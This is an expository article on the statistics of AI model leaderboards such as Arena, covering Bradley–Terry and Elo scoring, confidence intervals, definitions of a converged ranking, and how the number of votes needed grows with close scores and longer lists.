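# Convergence speed of ranking systems: how many votes a leaderboard needs to stabilise

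## How votes become a ranking, and how much one vote tells

The convergence speed of a ranking system is the number of judgements it needs before its order settles. Chess federations have for decades had to rate players from a limited number of games, and many public leaderboards of artificial intelligence (AI) models now use the same arithmetic. People compare the outputs of two models and vote for the better one, and software turns thousands of these votes into a ranked list with a score for each model. A single vote is noisy because tastes and prompts differ, and the weaker model wins a good share of the time. A ranking based on few votes is therefore partly luck, and it needs enough votes to make that luck small compared with the real differences between the models.

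### The blind vote

The best-known leaderboard of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which opened in 2023 and is now called Arena. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) describes the voting process. A visitor types their own question, and two unnamed models answer side by side. The visitor can keep chatting until one seems better and then vote for it, or choose "tie" or "both are bad". The models' names appear only after the vote. According to Arena's *FAQ*, only votes from this anonymous mode count towards the ranking, which limits the influence of brand loyalty.

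Chiang and colleagues ask voters to compare two answers rather than mark each out of ten, because strangers will not share a grading standard. Each vote therefore gives little information. It records that one judge preferred one answer to another on one question, but not by how much. The judge can also be an AI model, and the arithmetic is the same. Some votes are even less informative. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RSI Arena*, ran a similar site for chatbots that AI agents had trained, and in the first round they threw out 394 of 1,685 votes, for reasons such as voting too fast to have read both answers.

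### From votes to scores

Most of these leaderboards use the Bradley–Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Every competitor gets one number, its score, and the chance that one beats another depends only on the difference between their scores. On the Elo scale, which comes from chess, the formula is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

where d is the first model's score minus the second's and p is the chance that the first one wins the vote. A gap of 100 points means winning about 64% of votes, 200 points about 76%, and 400 points about 91%. Small gaps barely show in the results. A model that is 10 points better than its neighbour wins 51.4% of their votes, so it loses about 486 of every 1,000. (Papers do not all use the same base. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) has a conversion table with e in place of 10, under which 100 points come out as 56%.)

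Only the differences between scores matter on this scale. Adding 500 points to every score changes no prediction, so the software has to fix a reference point. Huang and colleagues, for instance, set the average score of all models to 1,000.

Giving each model a single rating is also a strong assumption, because it forces the gaps between models to add up. If A is 100 points above B, and B is 100 above C, then A has to beat C in 76% of votes, whatever A and C are like. The assumption is least accurate for near-copies, such as dated versions of one model, according to *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026). This is a problem for developers, who care about that comparison when deciding whether to ship a new version.

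There are two common ways to turn votes into scores. One is to take all the votes at once and find the scores that make the recorded results most probable, in practice with a logistic regression. With those scores, each model's expected number of wins, summed over its opponents, equals its actual number of wins. *SciArena* (2025), which covers a leaderboard for questions about scientific literature, represents each vote as a row of data with +1 for the model on the first side, −1 for the model on the second, and 0 for every other model. The order of the votes makes no difference.

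The other way is online Elo, which chess uses. It keeps a running score for each competitor and corrects it after every result:

new score = old score + K × (result − p)

Here the result is 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a draw, p is the chance of winning implied by the old scores, and K is a fixed step size. *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?* (2026) uses K = 32, so when two equally rated competitors meet, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. A competitor rated 100 points above its opponent gains 11.5 for winning and drops 20.5 for losing. The international chess federation uses a K of 40 for newcomers and 10 for top players, according to *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess*, published in *Chance*. Because K does not shrink as votes accumulate, the scores never fully settle.

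Arena first used online Elo, then dropped it. LMSYS, the research organisation where the site started, explained the change in its *Chatbot Arena* update of December 2023. A chess rating has to follow players who improve and work without a central archive of games. Arena has a record of every vote, and most of its models stay the same from month to month, so there is no reason to give recent votes more weight than older ones. Arena-Rank, the ranking code that LMArena (an earlier name of the site) later released as open source, likewise fits a Bradley–Terry model to all the votes together.

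### The comparison graph

The fit can reliably estimate the gap between two models that have never been compared directly, if both have been compared often enough with a third. Such indirect comparisons follow links in the comparison graph, a network in which every model is a node and every pair with at least one vote has a link. Ameli, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots*, assume that this graph is connected, meaning that a path of links runs from any model to any other.

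If the models fall into two groups with no votes between them, the votes cannot determine a single ranking. Adding 500 points to every model in one group changes none of the predictions for the votes that took place. The votes within each group can determine the order there, but not which group is better. *Marginal minimization and sup-norm expansions in perturbed optimization* (2025), a mathematical paper that covers this statistical model, therefore treats each separate piece of the graph on its own.

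Lester Ford showed in 1957 that even linked models have finite scores only if, however they are split into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. *Neural Bradley-Terry Rating* (2023) gives the simplest example of failure, a model that has won and never lost. Whatever score it is given, a higher one fits the votes better, so the estimate grows without limit. This happens easily to a strong new model with only a few votes.

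Real software often hides both problems. The fitting method that Huang and colleagues adopted from Arena includes a small penalty on extreme scores, which keeps every score finite. If the graph were disconnected, such a penalty would centre each group on the same average, even if the groups differed greatly in strength, and the result would look like an ordinary leaderboard.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) simulated 2,000 votes among seven models with true scores from 1,000 to 1,450, once with all pairs allowed and once with pairings that left the graph disconnected. With all pairs allowed, Arena's own code recovered the true order. With the disconnected graph, it still produced a complete list, but four of the seven models were out of place. The paper raises this concern because Arena retires so many models. It counted 47 on Arena's public list of retirements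 and another 205 that Arena had almost stopped showing to voters. The simulation does not show that Arena's graph is disconnected, and old votes still link the models they compared for as long as those votes stay in the fit.

### The precision of a score

When a model faces an equally strong opponent whose score is already known, each vote is like a fair coin toss, scored 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. The model's chance of winning, p, is 0.5, so each vote has a variance of p(1−p) = 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Over n votes, the model's win rate has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of 0.5/√n.

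To turn a win rate into a score one needs the steepness of the Elo curve. Its slope is p(1−p) × ln(10)/400, which between equals is 0.25 × 0.00576, or about 0.00144 per point. One percentage point of win rate is therefore worth about 7 Elo points. Dividing 0.5/√n by 0.00144 gives a standard error of about 347/√n points, and multiplying by 1.96, the usual factor for 95% confidence, gives the rule:

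95% score interval ≈ ± 681/√n points

A shorter derivation starts from p(1−p), which statisticians call the information in one vote. The standard error is one over the square root of the total information. For n votes between equally matched competitors, the total is 0.25n, so the standard error is 2/√n in natural units. One natural unit is 400/ln(10), or about 174 Elo points, which again gives a standard error of about 347/√n Elo points. People who test chess engines use the same figure. In Farina's forum thread *Estimating ELO difference*, Kai Laskos gives the error as 695/√N, using two standard deviations instead of 1.96.

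On a leaderboard, nobody knows the opponents' scores exactly, but Gao, Shen and Zhang (2021), in *Uncertainty quantification in the Bradley-Terry-Luce model*, proved that this matters little once a model has enough different opponents. The error in the model's score is then very nearly its wins minus the wins its true score predicts, divided by the sum of p(1−p) over its votes, because the opponents' errors mostly cancel. So n in the rule is the number of votes that involve the model, and the size of the whole leaderboard hardly matters.

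| Votes for the model | 95% interval on its win rate | 95% interval on its score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 percentage points | ±68 Elo points |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 | ±22 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 | ±7 |
| 100,000 | ±0.3 | ±2 |

These intervals are for one model. When two models each have n votes spread over many opponents, the interval for the gap between them is √2 times as wide, because the gap includes the errors of both. At 1,000 votes each, the interval is about ±30 points.

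The width of an interval shrinks with the square root of the number of votes, so halving it always takes four times as many votes. In 100 votes between two equal competitors, the number of wins for either one typically differs from 50 by about 5, which is 5% of the votes. In 400 votes, it typically differs from 200 by about 10, which is 2.5%. Narrowing an interval from ±68 to ±34 takes 300 more votes, while narrowing it from ±7 to ±3.5 takes 30,000 more.

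The rule rests on several assumptions, and they do not all err in the same direction.

The rule assumes that votes are independent. But about 90,000 people cast Arena's first 240,000 votes, so many votes came from the same people, and someone who likes long answers will like them every time. Votes correlated in this way carry less information than the same number of independent votes, so the true interval is wider than the rule gives.

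It also ignores ties. LMSYS counts a tie as half a win and half a loss, and results of one half scatter less than wins and losses do, so ties narrow the interval. Laskos's version of the formula puts the correction, between equals, at a factor of √(1−t), where t is the share of ties. With a third of results tied, ±681/√n becomes about ±556/√n. (Ameli and colleagues prefer to model a tie as an outcome in its own right, since half a win fits the pattern of real ties poorly.)

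A vote between unequal models provides less information because the result is easier to predict. At a gap of 200 points, a vote carries 73% of the information of a vote between equals, and at 400 points only a third. One contributor to Gobbato's thread *ELO error margin* warns that the approximation fails beyond about 300 points. The opponents also have to be well spread across the graph. If two large groups of models are connected only by 100 votes between one pair, the gap between the groups is uncertain by at least ±68 points, even with a million votes inside each group. *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) states more generally that precision depends jointly on the shape of the graph and the spread of the scores.

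The rule still does well on real data. The scores in the second round of *RSI Arena* used 1,096 votes among eleven models, about 199 per model, for which the rule gives ±48 points. Roughly a quarter of accepted votes were ties or "both are bad", and accounting for them lowers the estimate to ±42. Huang and colleagues computed intervals by redrawing the recorded votes at random 1,000 times and refitting. Their intervals average ±43 and range from ±37 to ±58. The close agreement is partly luck, since their fit also corrects for answer length and formatting and some models got more votes than others, but the rule is good enough for planning.

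### What a vote costs

The number of votes a ranking needs matters because votes can take time and money to collect. According to Stockfish's *FAQ*, measuring an accurate Elo difference between top chess engines typically takes tens of thousands of games, but computers can play them unattended at little cost. Human judgement takes people's time, and wages too if the judges are employees. When Chiang and colleagues had graduate students check answers carefully against outside sources, each comparison took three to five minutes. At that pace, 10,000 votes would take between 500 and 830 hours.

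Arena's voters are unpaid volunteers, and it can't control when they vote. In early 2024 it was collecting 1,000 to 2,000 votes a day for more than 50 models. Each vote compares two models, so an even split would have given each model 40 to 80 votes a day. At that rate, a model's rating would have taken two to four weeks to reach ±22 points and four to eight months to reach ±7 points.

Few models get that long. LMSYS added nine new ones in November 2023 alone. Under the retirement criteria that Singh and colleagues quote, Arena may drop a model after 3,000 votes if its series has two more recent members, and 3,000 votes give a margin of about ±12 points. The pace has not slowed in 2026. Of the models that did the training in *RSI Arena*, GLM-5.3 came out on August 14, Grok 4.7 on September 21 and Step 5 Preview on October 15. Huang and colleagues had the same problem when their second round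 closed after two days with the order of the leaders unsettled. They arranged an extra round among three of the leaders, which brought in 121 more votes. The top two still ended only 7 points apart, and the nominal leader came out ahead in only 58% of the redrawn samples.

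## Definitions of a converged ranking

There is no standard definition of a converged ranking. Researchers use at least half a dozen, and the number of votes needed can differ between them by a factor of thousands, even for the same models and voters. Three of the definitions compare the published order with the true ranking, which is the order that unlimited votes from the same voters on the same prompts would give. They require exact agreement, a small enough Kendall distance, or the right top k. Only simulations can use these definitions, because nobody knows the true ranking of real models. Three others need only the votes. They require narrow score intervals, rank intervals that no longer overlap, or an order that stops changing between updates. A live leaderboard can compute all three, but they measure how precise or steady a ranking is, so a ranking can meet them and still be wrong.

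Suppose four models have true scores of 1520, 1500, 1498 and 1400, so the gaps between neighbours are 20, 2 and 98 points. Each model gets n votes against a large pool of other models of similar strength. The ±681/√n rule applies to each model, and their errors are independent.

### Agreement with the true ranking

The strictest definition requires the ranking to match the true order exactly. *K-Sort Arena* (2024), which presents a leaderboard for image and video generators, simulates 50 models with preset ranks and counts the comparisons until the mean squared error of the ranked positions is "consistently zero". If two neighbours swap places, each is one position off and the error is 2/50, or 0.04, so a single swap anywhere in the list means the ranking has not converged. The error must stay at zero because a noisy ranking can match the true order by chance and lose it with the next vote.

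Under exact agreement, the closest pair of models determines how many votes are needed. In the example, that pair scores 1500 and 1498. The standard error of the estimated gap is √2 times that of one score, or about 491/√n points. For the pair to come out in the right order in 95% of runs, the true gap of 2 points must equal 1.645 standard errors, which takes about 163,000 votes per model. The other pairs need far fewer votes to be ordered reliably.

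If the two models were exactly equal, no number of votes would be enough. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (Falahatgar, Pichapati and colleagues, 2017) points out that algorithms that rely on a minimum gap between items never stop when two items tie, and uses a tolerance, ε, instead. A ranking is good enough if, whenever it places one item above another, the higher one would win at least 50% − ε of their comparisons. If ε is one percentage point, or about 7 Elo points, only pairs further apart than that have to be in the right order. The 1500 and 1498 models can then appear in either order, and the example needs about 2,000 votes per model instead of 163,000.

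A tolerance can also be set on Kendall distance, the number of model pairs that two rankings put in opposite order. Dividing it by the total number of pairs, m(m−1)/2 for m models, gives a share between 0 and 1. Four models make six pairs, so a ranking that swaps the 1500 and 1498 models has a distance of 1, or a share of 0.17. If one wrong pair is acceptable, about 1,350 votes per model are enough in 95% of runs. By that point the 1400 model is safely last, so two or more pairs can be wrong only if the 1498 model is ranked above the 1520 model, despite being 22 points lower.

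A ranking can have a low Kendall share even when every model has the wrong rank. For example, 100 models form 4,950 pairs. If first and second place swap, third and fourth swap, and so on down the list, only 50 pairs are wrong, a share of about 1%. Kendall distance also gives equal weight to swaps at the top and bottom of the list, and to swaps between models 2 points apart and 200 points apart.

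Many readers care only about the leaders. Shah and Wainwright (2015), in *Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons*, study when a method finds exactly the right set of k best items, in any order. They define the true ranking by each item's chance of beating a randomly chosen item, which does not require the Bradley–Terry model but gives the same order when that model holds. A full ranking is correct exactly when its top k items are the right set for every k.

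The number of votes needed to identify the top k models depends mostly on the gap between ranks k and k + 1, so a larger k can require more votes or fewer. In the example, identifying the top model correctly in 95% of runs takes about 2,000 votes per model. Identifying the top two takes 163,000, but identifying the top three takes about 100 because a 98-point gap separates third from fourth. People who run leaderboards usually advertise a "top ten" without checking the gap between tenth and eleventh.

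Shah and Wainwright also allow some errors. They accept a reported top k with up to h wrong items. Each wrong item takes the place of a correct one, so up to 2h items can appear in only one of the reported and true sets. *Approximate Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2018) shows that the number of comparisons falls as h rises. The relevant gaps are then between models on either side of a band around the boundary, and the closest contenders inside the band don't need to be separated.

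### Ranking error over time

Lanctot, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Active Evaluation of General Agents*, give a formal account of how efficiently an algorithm ranks. In each round the algorithm chooses a task and two AI agents, receives their scores on the task, and publishes a new ranking of all m agents. The researchers compare this ranking with the true one after every round. Their first measure covers membership of the top k:

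top-k identification error = 1 − (true top-k agents in the reported top k) / k

If the reported top three contains two of the true top three, the error is 1/3. This measure ignores the order within the top k, so the second measure adds it:

generalised ranking error = α × identification error + (1 − α) × Kendall share

α = (m − k) / (m − 1)

The Kendall share here covers only the true top k agents and uses their relative order in the reported ranking, wherever they appear in it. At k = 1, the weight α is 1 and only identification counts. At k = m, every agent is in the top k, α is 0, and the measure is the ordinary Kendall share of the whole ranking.

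Suppose the reported order of the four models is 1520, 1498, 1500, 1400, with the close pair swapped:

| k | Weight α | Identification error | Kendall share within the true top k | Generalised ranking error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 2 | 2/3 | 1/2 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 0 | 1/3 | 0.22 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1/6 | 0.17 |

The same harmless swap produces an error from 0 to 0.33, depending on k. The weighting is also odd on a long leaderboard. With 200 models and k = 10, α is 190/199, so the order within the top ten carries less than 5% of the weight. A ranking with the right top ten in exactly reverse order would have an error of only 0.045.

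The third measure, the average generalised ranking error, is the mean of this error over all rounds from 1 to T. It does not show when a ranking becomes good, and which method has the lower average can depend on T. For example, one hypothetical method has an error of 0.5 for 100 rounds and 0.02 afterwards, while another has an error of 0.2 for 600 rounds and zero afterwards. The first has the lower average over 1,000 rounds (0.068 against 0.12), but the second has the lower average over 10,000 rounds (0.012 against 0.025). Counting the rounds until the error falls below a threshold gives a different comparison, which depends on the threshold. The first method needs 100 rounds to fall below 0.05 and the second needs 600, but the first never falls below 0.01.

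An average error over T rounds should be reported with T, and a time-to-threshold count with its threshold. The average suits a leaderboard that people consult while votes are still coming in, because it counts every early error. It is less useful for deciding when to stop, because those early errors keep it above zero even after the ranking has become perfect. It may also be low at round 10,000 even though a small error never goes away.

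All three measures need the true ranking, which Lanctot and colleagues have only for synthetic data. For recorded scores of game-playing agents on 57 Atari games, they instead use the ranking with the smallest average Kendall distance to the 57 per-game rankings. Error measured against such a substitute shows how fast an algorithm reaches the ranking that the complete data would give, which may not be the true ranking.

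### Intervals on scores and ranks

A live leaderboard has to judge convergence from its own uncertainty, and the simplest rule is to stop once every score interval is narrower than some target. *CoArena* (2026), which describes a leaderboard for AI agents that operate computers, simulates a leaderboard of five agents. The half-width of the leader's 95% interval falls from 112 Elo points after 100 total votes to 52 after 300 and 41 after 600. About 240 of those 600 votes involve the leader, and the ±681/√n rule gives ±44 for 240 votes.

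A target for the width ignores the gaps. An interval of ±10 points takes about 4,600 votes per model whether the nearest rival is 200 points away or 2. For the order to follow from the intervals, they have to be narrow compared with the gaps, and a common rule is therefore that the intervals of neighbouring models must not overlap. Two intervals of ±681/√n separate when 2 × 681/√n is smaller than the gap, so

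n = (1,362 / gap)²

The alternative is to test the difference directly, by computing one interval for the gap and checking whether it excludes zero. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) calls the order of two models "statistically resolved" when it does. The gap then only has to exceed √2 × 681/√n points, not 2 × 681/√n, so the direct test needs half as many votes:

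| Question | Gap that matters | Votes per model, separate 95% intervals | Votes per model, direct 95% test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is last? | 98 points | about 190 | about 97 |
| Who is first? | 20 points | about 4,600 | about 2,300 |
| What is the full order? | 2 points | about 464,000 | about 232,000 |

Last place is clear after about 190 votes per model, but the full order takes about 2,400 times as many. Almost all of those votes are needed to order two models so close that the better one would win only 50.3% of the votes between them.

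These counts assume that the estimated gap equals the true gap. In practice, the estimate is too large about as often as it is too small, so each test succeeds in about half of runs at its given count. With 4,600 votes per model, for example, the intervals of the top two models are separate in about 50% of runs, while the direct test detects a difference in about 79%.

The direct test achieves its gain at the error rate people intend, whereas requiring separate 95% intervals is much stricter. In the ecology paper *Contrasting Diversity Values*, MacGregor-Fors and Payton (2013) simulated pairs of samples from the same population 10,000 times for each of many settings. In a typical setting the two 95% intervals overlapped 99.5% of the time, so requiring separate intervals gives an error rate of about 0.5% rather than 5%. Using 84% intervals comes closest to a 5% test. The stricter rule hides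 a fairly clear result in a worked example from *CoArena* with 80 to 87 votes per agent. The leader's interval overlaps the runner-up's, but the leader comes first in 97.3% of random draws.

Overlapping intervals are not evidence of a tie. Mathieu (2025) explains in *Visual tests using several safe confidence intervals* that intervals based on few samples are very likely to overlap, so a rule that treats overlap as equality would nearly always declare a tie early on. Mathieu's test declares a tie only if the intervals overlap and together span less than a difference chosen in advance. With ordinary score intervals and a chosen difference of 20 points, the models rated 1500 and 1498 would be declared tied after about 5,700 votes each. This takes far fewer votes than finding out which model is better, and for most users the result is probably more useful.

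Pairwise tests also yield rank intervals. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) computes a model's best possible rank as one plus the number of models that tested better than it, and its worst as the total number of models minus the number that tested worse. Once the tests have settled every pair except the models rated 1500 and 1498, the four rank intervals are 1–1, 2–3, 2–3 and 4–4. A model is certainly in the top k if its worst possible rank is k or better, so the top one and the top three are known, but the top two is not. *Rank Confidence Sequences* (Khosravi and Huo, 2026), whose method for benchmark scores stays valid under repeated checking, also sorts models into tiers. It places a model one tier below the lowest-tier model that tested better than it. In the example, this gives three tiers, with the close pair sharing the middle one.

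A ranking involves many tests, and each can give a wrong result. For all the intervals to hold at once with 95% confidence, each test has to be stricter. The simplest correction divides the 5% error rate by the number of pairs. For the six pairs in the example, this raises the number of votes needed to establish the full order with direct tests from 232,000 per model to about 420,000, nearly as many as separate intervals require.

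Neuhof and Benjamini (2026), in *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, computed rank intervals for 45 models from a public set of Arena votes, using only models with more than 2,000 votes each. They corrected for the multiple comparisons involving each model, but not across all models at once. Although the score intervals look narrow, at roughly ±6 to ±12 points, only the leader, Gemini 2.5 Pro, had a rank interval that overlapped no other. The rank interval for the model in 14th place ran from 9th to 20th.

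Their results also show that two models' rank intervals can overlap even when the order of the two is settled. OpenAI's o3 had a rank interval of 2–7 and Gemini 2.5 Flash had 4–8, although o3 was 19 points ahead and their score intervals did not overlap. The rank intervals are wide because other models have scores close to theirs. Requiring that no rank intervals overlap is therefore a sensible way to define a fully converged ranking, but a poor way to compare two particular models.

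When two models tie for first place, Neuhof and Benjamini assign each of them both ranks, 1 and 2, and a valid interval has to include both. A popular shortcut is to resample the data many times and record the range of ranks each model gets. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, these ranges contained the true ranks 98% of the time without ties but only 66% of the time with ties. Intervals built from pairwise tests contained them 98% of the time even with ties. Resampling does worse with ties because one of the tied models is ahead by luck in the original data, and the resampled data tend to reproduce that lead.

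Some analysts ignore gaps too small to matter, and the effect on convergence depends on how they do it. Falahatgar and colleagues' tolerance makes a ranking easier to accept. But *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) counts one model as better than another only if its accuracy is more than two percentage points higher. Under this stricter rule, rank intervals that had been clearly separate overlapped.

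### An order that stops changing

The easiest definition to apply is that a ranking has converged if its order did not change in the last update, or in the last ten. It is also the weakest, because the order can stay the same when few or no votes arrive.

Even with a steady flow of votes, a leaderboard can look stable before its scores are accurate, because the effect of each new vote shrinks much faster than the error in the scores. When software refits all n votes together, one more vote between equally strong models moves a model's score by about 347/n points, while the score's typical error is 347/√n points. At 10,000 votes, a single vote moves the score by 0.03 points, but the score is still typically off by 3.5.

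Suppose two models with true ratings of 1500 and 1498 have 10,000 votes each. There is a 34% chance that the leaderboard ranks them in the wrong order. If the weaker model is 5 points ahead and each model gains 40 votes a day, about what each would have received on Arena in early 2024 if votes were split evenly among models, the estimated gap typically moves by 0.3 points a day. After 100 days, there is about a 91% chance that the order would still be wrong, and anyone who compared daily snapshots would probably have called the ranking converged. A report of stability therefore means little unless it gives the number of new votes between snapshots.

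*Randomized Kaczmarz for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2016) defines a simulated run as converged when its ranking error, rather than its order, stays practically the same over the next 500 steps. Measuring this error requires the true ranking, and the error can level off while it is still large. In the experiment, ranks settled much sooner than scores. This fits the four-model example, where the 1400 model is almost certainly last after 100 votes although its score is still uncertain by ±68 points.

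Online Elo scores never stop moving, but their expected values can settle. *New insights into Elo algorithm for practitioners and statisticians* (2026) uses this convergence in expectation, in which each player's average score over many hypothetical repetitions of the same season settles in a time inversely proportional to the step size K. In any single run, the score keeps fluctuating around that average with a variance of about sK/2, where s is the scale of the ratings, 174 points for Elo. For K = 32, the standard deviation is about 53 points, so a model with a true lead of 20 points would be ahead only about 61% of the time, however many votes had come in. *Convergence and stationary distribution of Elo rating systems* (2024) proves that for small K the spread shrinks in proportion to √K, so halving the fluctuations means cutting K to a quarter and waiting four times as long for the averages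 to settle.

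## Theory: how the vote count grows with close scores and more models

Most definitions of convergence come down to telling close models apart, so the theory starts with just two models and the votes between them.

### Two models

Suppose the better model wins a share p of the votes. After n votes, the observed share has a standard error of about 0.5/√n. A 95% test declares a winner when the observed share is more than 1.96 standard errors away from one half. For the test to succeed in 80% of runs (statisticians call this 80% power), the true share has to lie another 0.84 standard errors further out, because 80% of a bell curve lies above the point 0.84 standard deviations below its centre. The distance from one half must therefore be 2.8 standard errors:

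p − 0.5 = 2.8 × 0.5/√n, so n = 1.96/(p − 0.5)²

(The 1.96 in the last formula is 1.4 squared. That it equals the usual 95% factor is a coincidence.)

| Gap | Better model's share of votes | Direct votes needed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 points | 64.0% | about 100 |
| 50 | 57.1% | about 380 |
| 20 | 52.9% | about 2,400 |
| 10 | 51.4% | about 9,500 |
| 2 | 50.3% | about 237,000 |

For gaps up to about 100 points, the formula gives roughly 947,000 divided by the square of the gap, so halving the gap quadruples the number of votes needed. Putting the right model in front in 95% of runs, without requiring a significant test result, takes about a third as many votes.

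Counts from real votes fit this. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) drew small samples from the recorded human votes on 23 pairs of AI systems with clear gaps, and looked for the smallest sample size that gave the same winner as the full data in at least 95% of draws. Of the three sizes it tried, 25 votes were enough for 15 pairs, 50 for another seven, and 100 for the last one. By the formula, 25 votes are enough for gaps above about 119 points, and 100 votes for gaps above about 58. The counts are this low only because the study left out close pairs.

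The gap depends on the voters as well as the models. When two small AI models, Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, acted as judges in the same study, 25 verdicts were enough for 22 of the 23 pairs. Their verdicts varied less than the votes of many different people, which has the same effect as a larger gap.

### Sorting many models

If every vote correctly named the better model, ranking would take few votes. There are n! possible orders of n models, and each vote can at best halve the number still possible, so any method needs at least log₂(n!) votes in the worst case. For 50 models, that is about 214. For long lists, this minimum approaches n log₂ n, and ordinary sorting programs come close to it.

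Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, worked out exactly how many more comparisons sorting needs because of noise in the simplest case. In that case, every comparison has the same probability of being wrong, and the sorting method chooses each pair based on earlier answers. Sorting n items then takes a constant times n log₂ n comparisons, and the constant has two parts.

The first part is lost information. If each answer is right 64% of the time, as with a 100-point gap, it carries only 0.057 bits, so it takes about 17 noisy answers to replace one reliable answer. The second part is the cost of checking neighbours. A list of n items has n − 1 neighbouring pairs, and all of them have to be right, so the chance of error on each pair can be no more than about 1/n. This adds about 4 to the constant. For 50 models the total is roughly 6,100 votes. If every answer is right only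 51.4% of the time, as with a 10-point gap, the total is about 590,000. A gap one-tenth the size costs about 100 times as many votes, just as it does with two models. (Both totals leave out smaller terms that matter less as the list grows.)

### Bounds for random pairs

On a real leaderboard, some pairs of models are much easier to rank than others, and the software may choose pairs at random. Several theorems cover this case, with different assumptions and guarantees. They give the number of votes needed only up to an unknown constant, which is what "of order" means below.

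In *Rank Centrality*, Negahban, Oh and Shah (2012) assume that the Bradley–Terry model holds and that the strongest model is at most a fixed number of times as strong as the weakest. Strength means 10^(score/400), so a 400-point lead makes a model ten times as strong. They prove that, for n models, slightly more than order n log n votes on random pairs are enough for accurate scores. Fewer than order n log n are not enough, because some models would probably have no votes. With 50 models, about 170 random votes give a 95% chance that every model has appeared at least once.

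Accurate scores do not guarantee the right order, so an exact result has to depend on the gap. Chen, Fan and colleagues (2017), in *Spectral Method and Regularized MLE Are Both Optimal for Top-K Ranking*, keep the same assumptions and ask for exactly the right top k. The total number of votes is then of order

n log n / Δ²

where Δ is the difference in strength between ranks k and k + 1, as a fraction of the top model's strength. They pair this with an earlier result by Yuxin Chen and Changho Suh, who proved that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case.

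Shah and Wainwright get a bound of the same form by counting wins, without assuming the Bradley–Terry model. Their Δ is the difference between two adjacent items' chances of beating a random item. The smallest Δ in the list determines how many votes a full ranking needs.

The formula contains n and 1/Δ² because there are n models and each needs a number of votes proportional to 1/Δ². It contains log n because a longer list has more pairs that could be ranked in the wrong order. The log n term matters least in practice. Getting all 49 neighbouring pairs of a 50-model list right in 95% of runs takes about 3.5 times as many votes per model as getting one such pair right. With 200 models, it takes about 4.5 times as many.

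### Why a longer list costs so much more

In these formulas, the total number of votes grows almost in proportion to the number of models, n, if the gaps between scores stay the same. But new models usually land among the old ones, which narrows the gaps. If n models are evenly spaced over a fixed range of scores, the gap between neighbours is the range divided by n − 1. Doubling the number of models roughly halves every gap, so each model needs about four times as many votes. With twice as many models, the total grows about eightfold, so it scales roughly with the cube of n.

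The table applies the two-model standard (95% confidence, 80% power) to every neighbouring pair in a field 270 points wide. One column assumes all votes go to neighbouring pairs, and the other assumes they are spread evenly over all pairs. For the even spread, the ±681/√n rule for each model's score implies about 1.9 million/gap² votes per model.

| Models | Gap between neighbours | Total votes, neighbouring pairs only | Total votes, all pairs |
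|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 points | 9,500 | 10,500 |
| 19 | 15 | 76,000 | 80,000 |
| 37 | 7.5 | 606,000 | 623,000 |

So 10 models need about 10,000 votes, and 19 models over the same range of scores need about 78,000. The choice of which pairs get the votes makes little difference to these totals. Even someone who already knew the order would need enough votes to confirm every small gap.

With votes spread over all pairs, the full ranking is correct in about 98% of runs for 10 models, 95% for 19 and 91% for 37. Keeping it at 95% as the list grows takes an extra factor of log n, so the number of votes needed grows as n³ log n. *Optimal Full Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (Chen, Gao and Zhang, 2021) proves a bound for roughly evenly spaced scores that implies the same growth rate.

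Their bound also covers new models that widen the range of scores instead of filling it in. The gaps between neighbouring models then stay the same, but with random pairs the total still grows as n² log n, because more and more votes go to pairs where one model is almost sure to win. A vote between models 800 points apart carries only 4% of the information of a vote between equals. To avoid this waste when estimating scores, Chen and colleagues first sort the players into leagues of similar strength, then use only the games between close opponents.

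A full order takes the fewest votes when scores are evenly spaced. Randomly spread scores will include some near-ties. If ten models are placed at random over 270 points, the smallest gap averages 2.7 points, compared with 30 under even spacing, and separating that pair takes over 100 times as many votes. The typical smallest gap shrinks with the square of the number of models, n, so if every model gets the same number of votes, the total for a full order grows roughly as the fifth power of n rather than the cube. Collecting that many votes is not a sensible plan, and it is better to aim for something easier than a full order.

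### The cube law for leagues

Ben-Naim and Hengartner, in *How to Choose a Champion*, also arrive at a cube, but for finding only the best team and under different assumptions. In their model league of N teams, the weaker team wins any game with the same probability, say 25%, however large the gap in strength. Every team plays the same number of games against random opponents, and the team with the most wins is the champion.

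The best two teams have identical chances against every other team, so only the games between them show which is better. These make up about 1 in N of each team's games, so after t games each, the best team's expected lead is proportional to t/N, while the variation due to luck is typically proportional to √t. The lead exceeds this variation when t is of order N², which means of order N³ games in total for N teams. Simulations with 25% upsets agreed with this result. In an ordinary season, where each pair meets once or twice, about √N teams still have a realistic chance of finishing first.

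The cubic growth comes from ranking by total wins, which mixes a few informative games with many uninformative ones. If a team beats a rival 75% of the time, about 31 games between them are enough to show that it is better. Gu and Xu make the same assumption about errors, so their method would sort the whole league in order N log N games. Shah and Wainwright also get n³ log n for a full ranking by counting wins when the odds of an upset are fixed. Under the Bradley–Terry model, in contrast, neighbours in a crowded field are hard to separate even head to head, regardless of how the games are counted.

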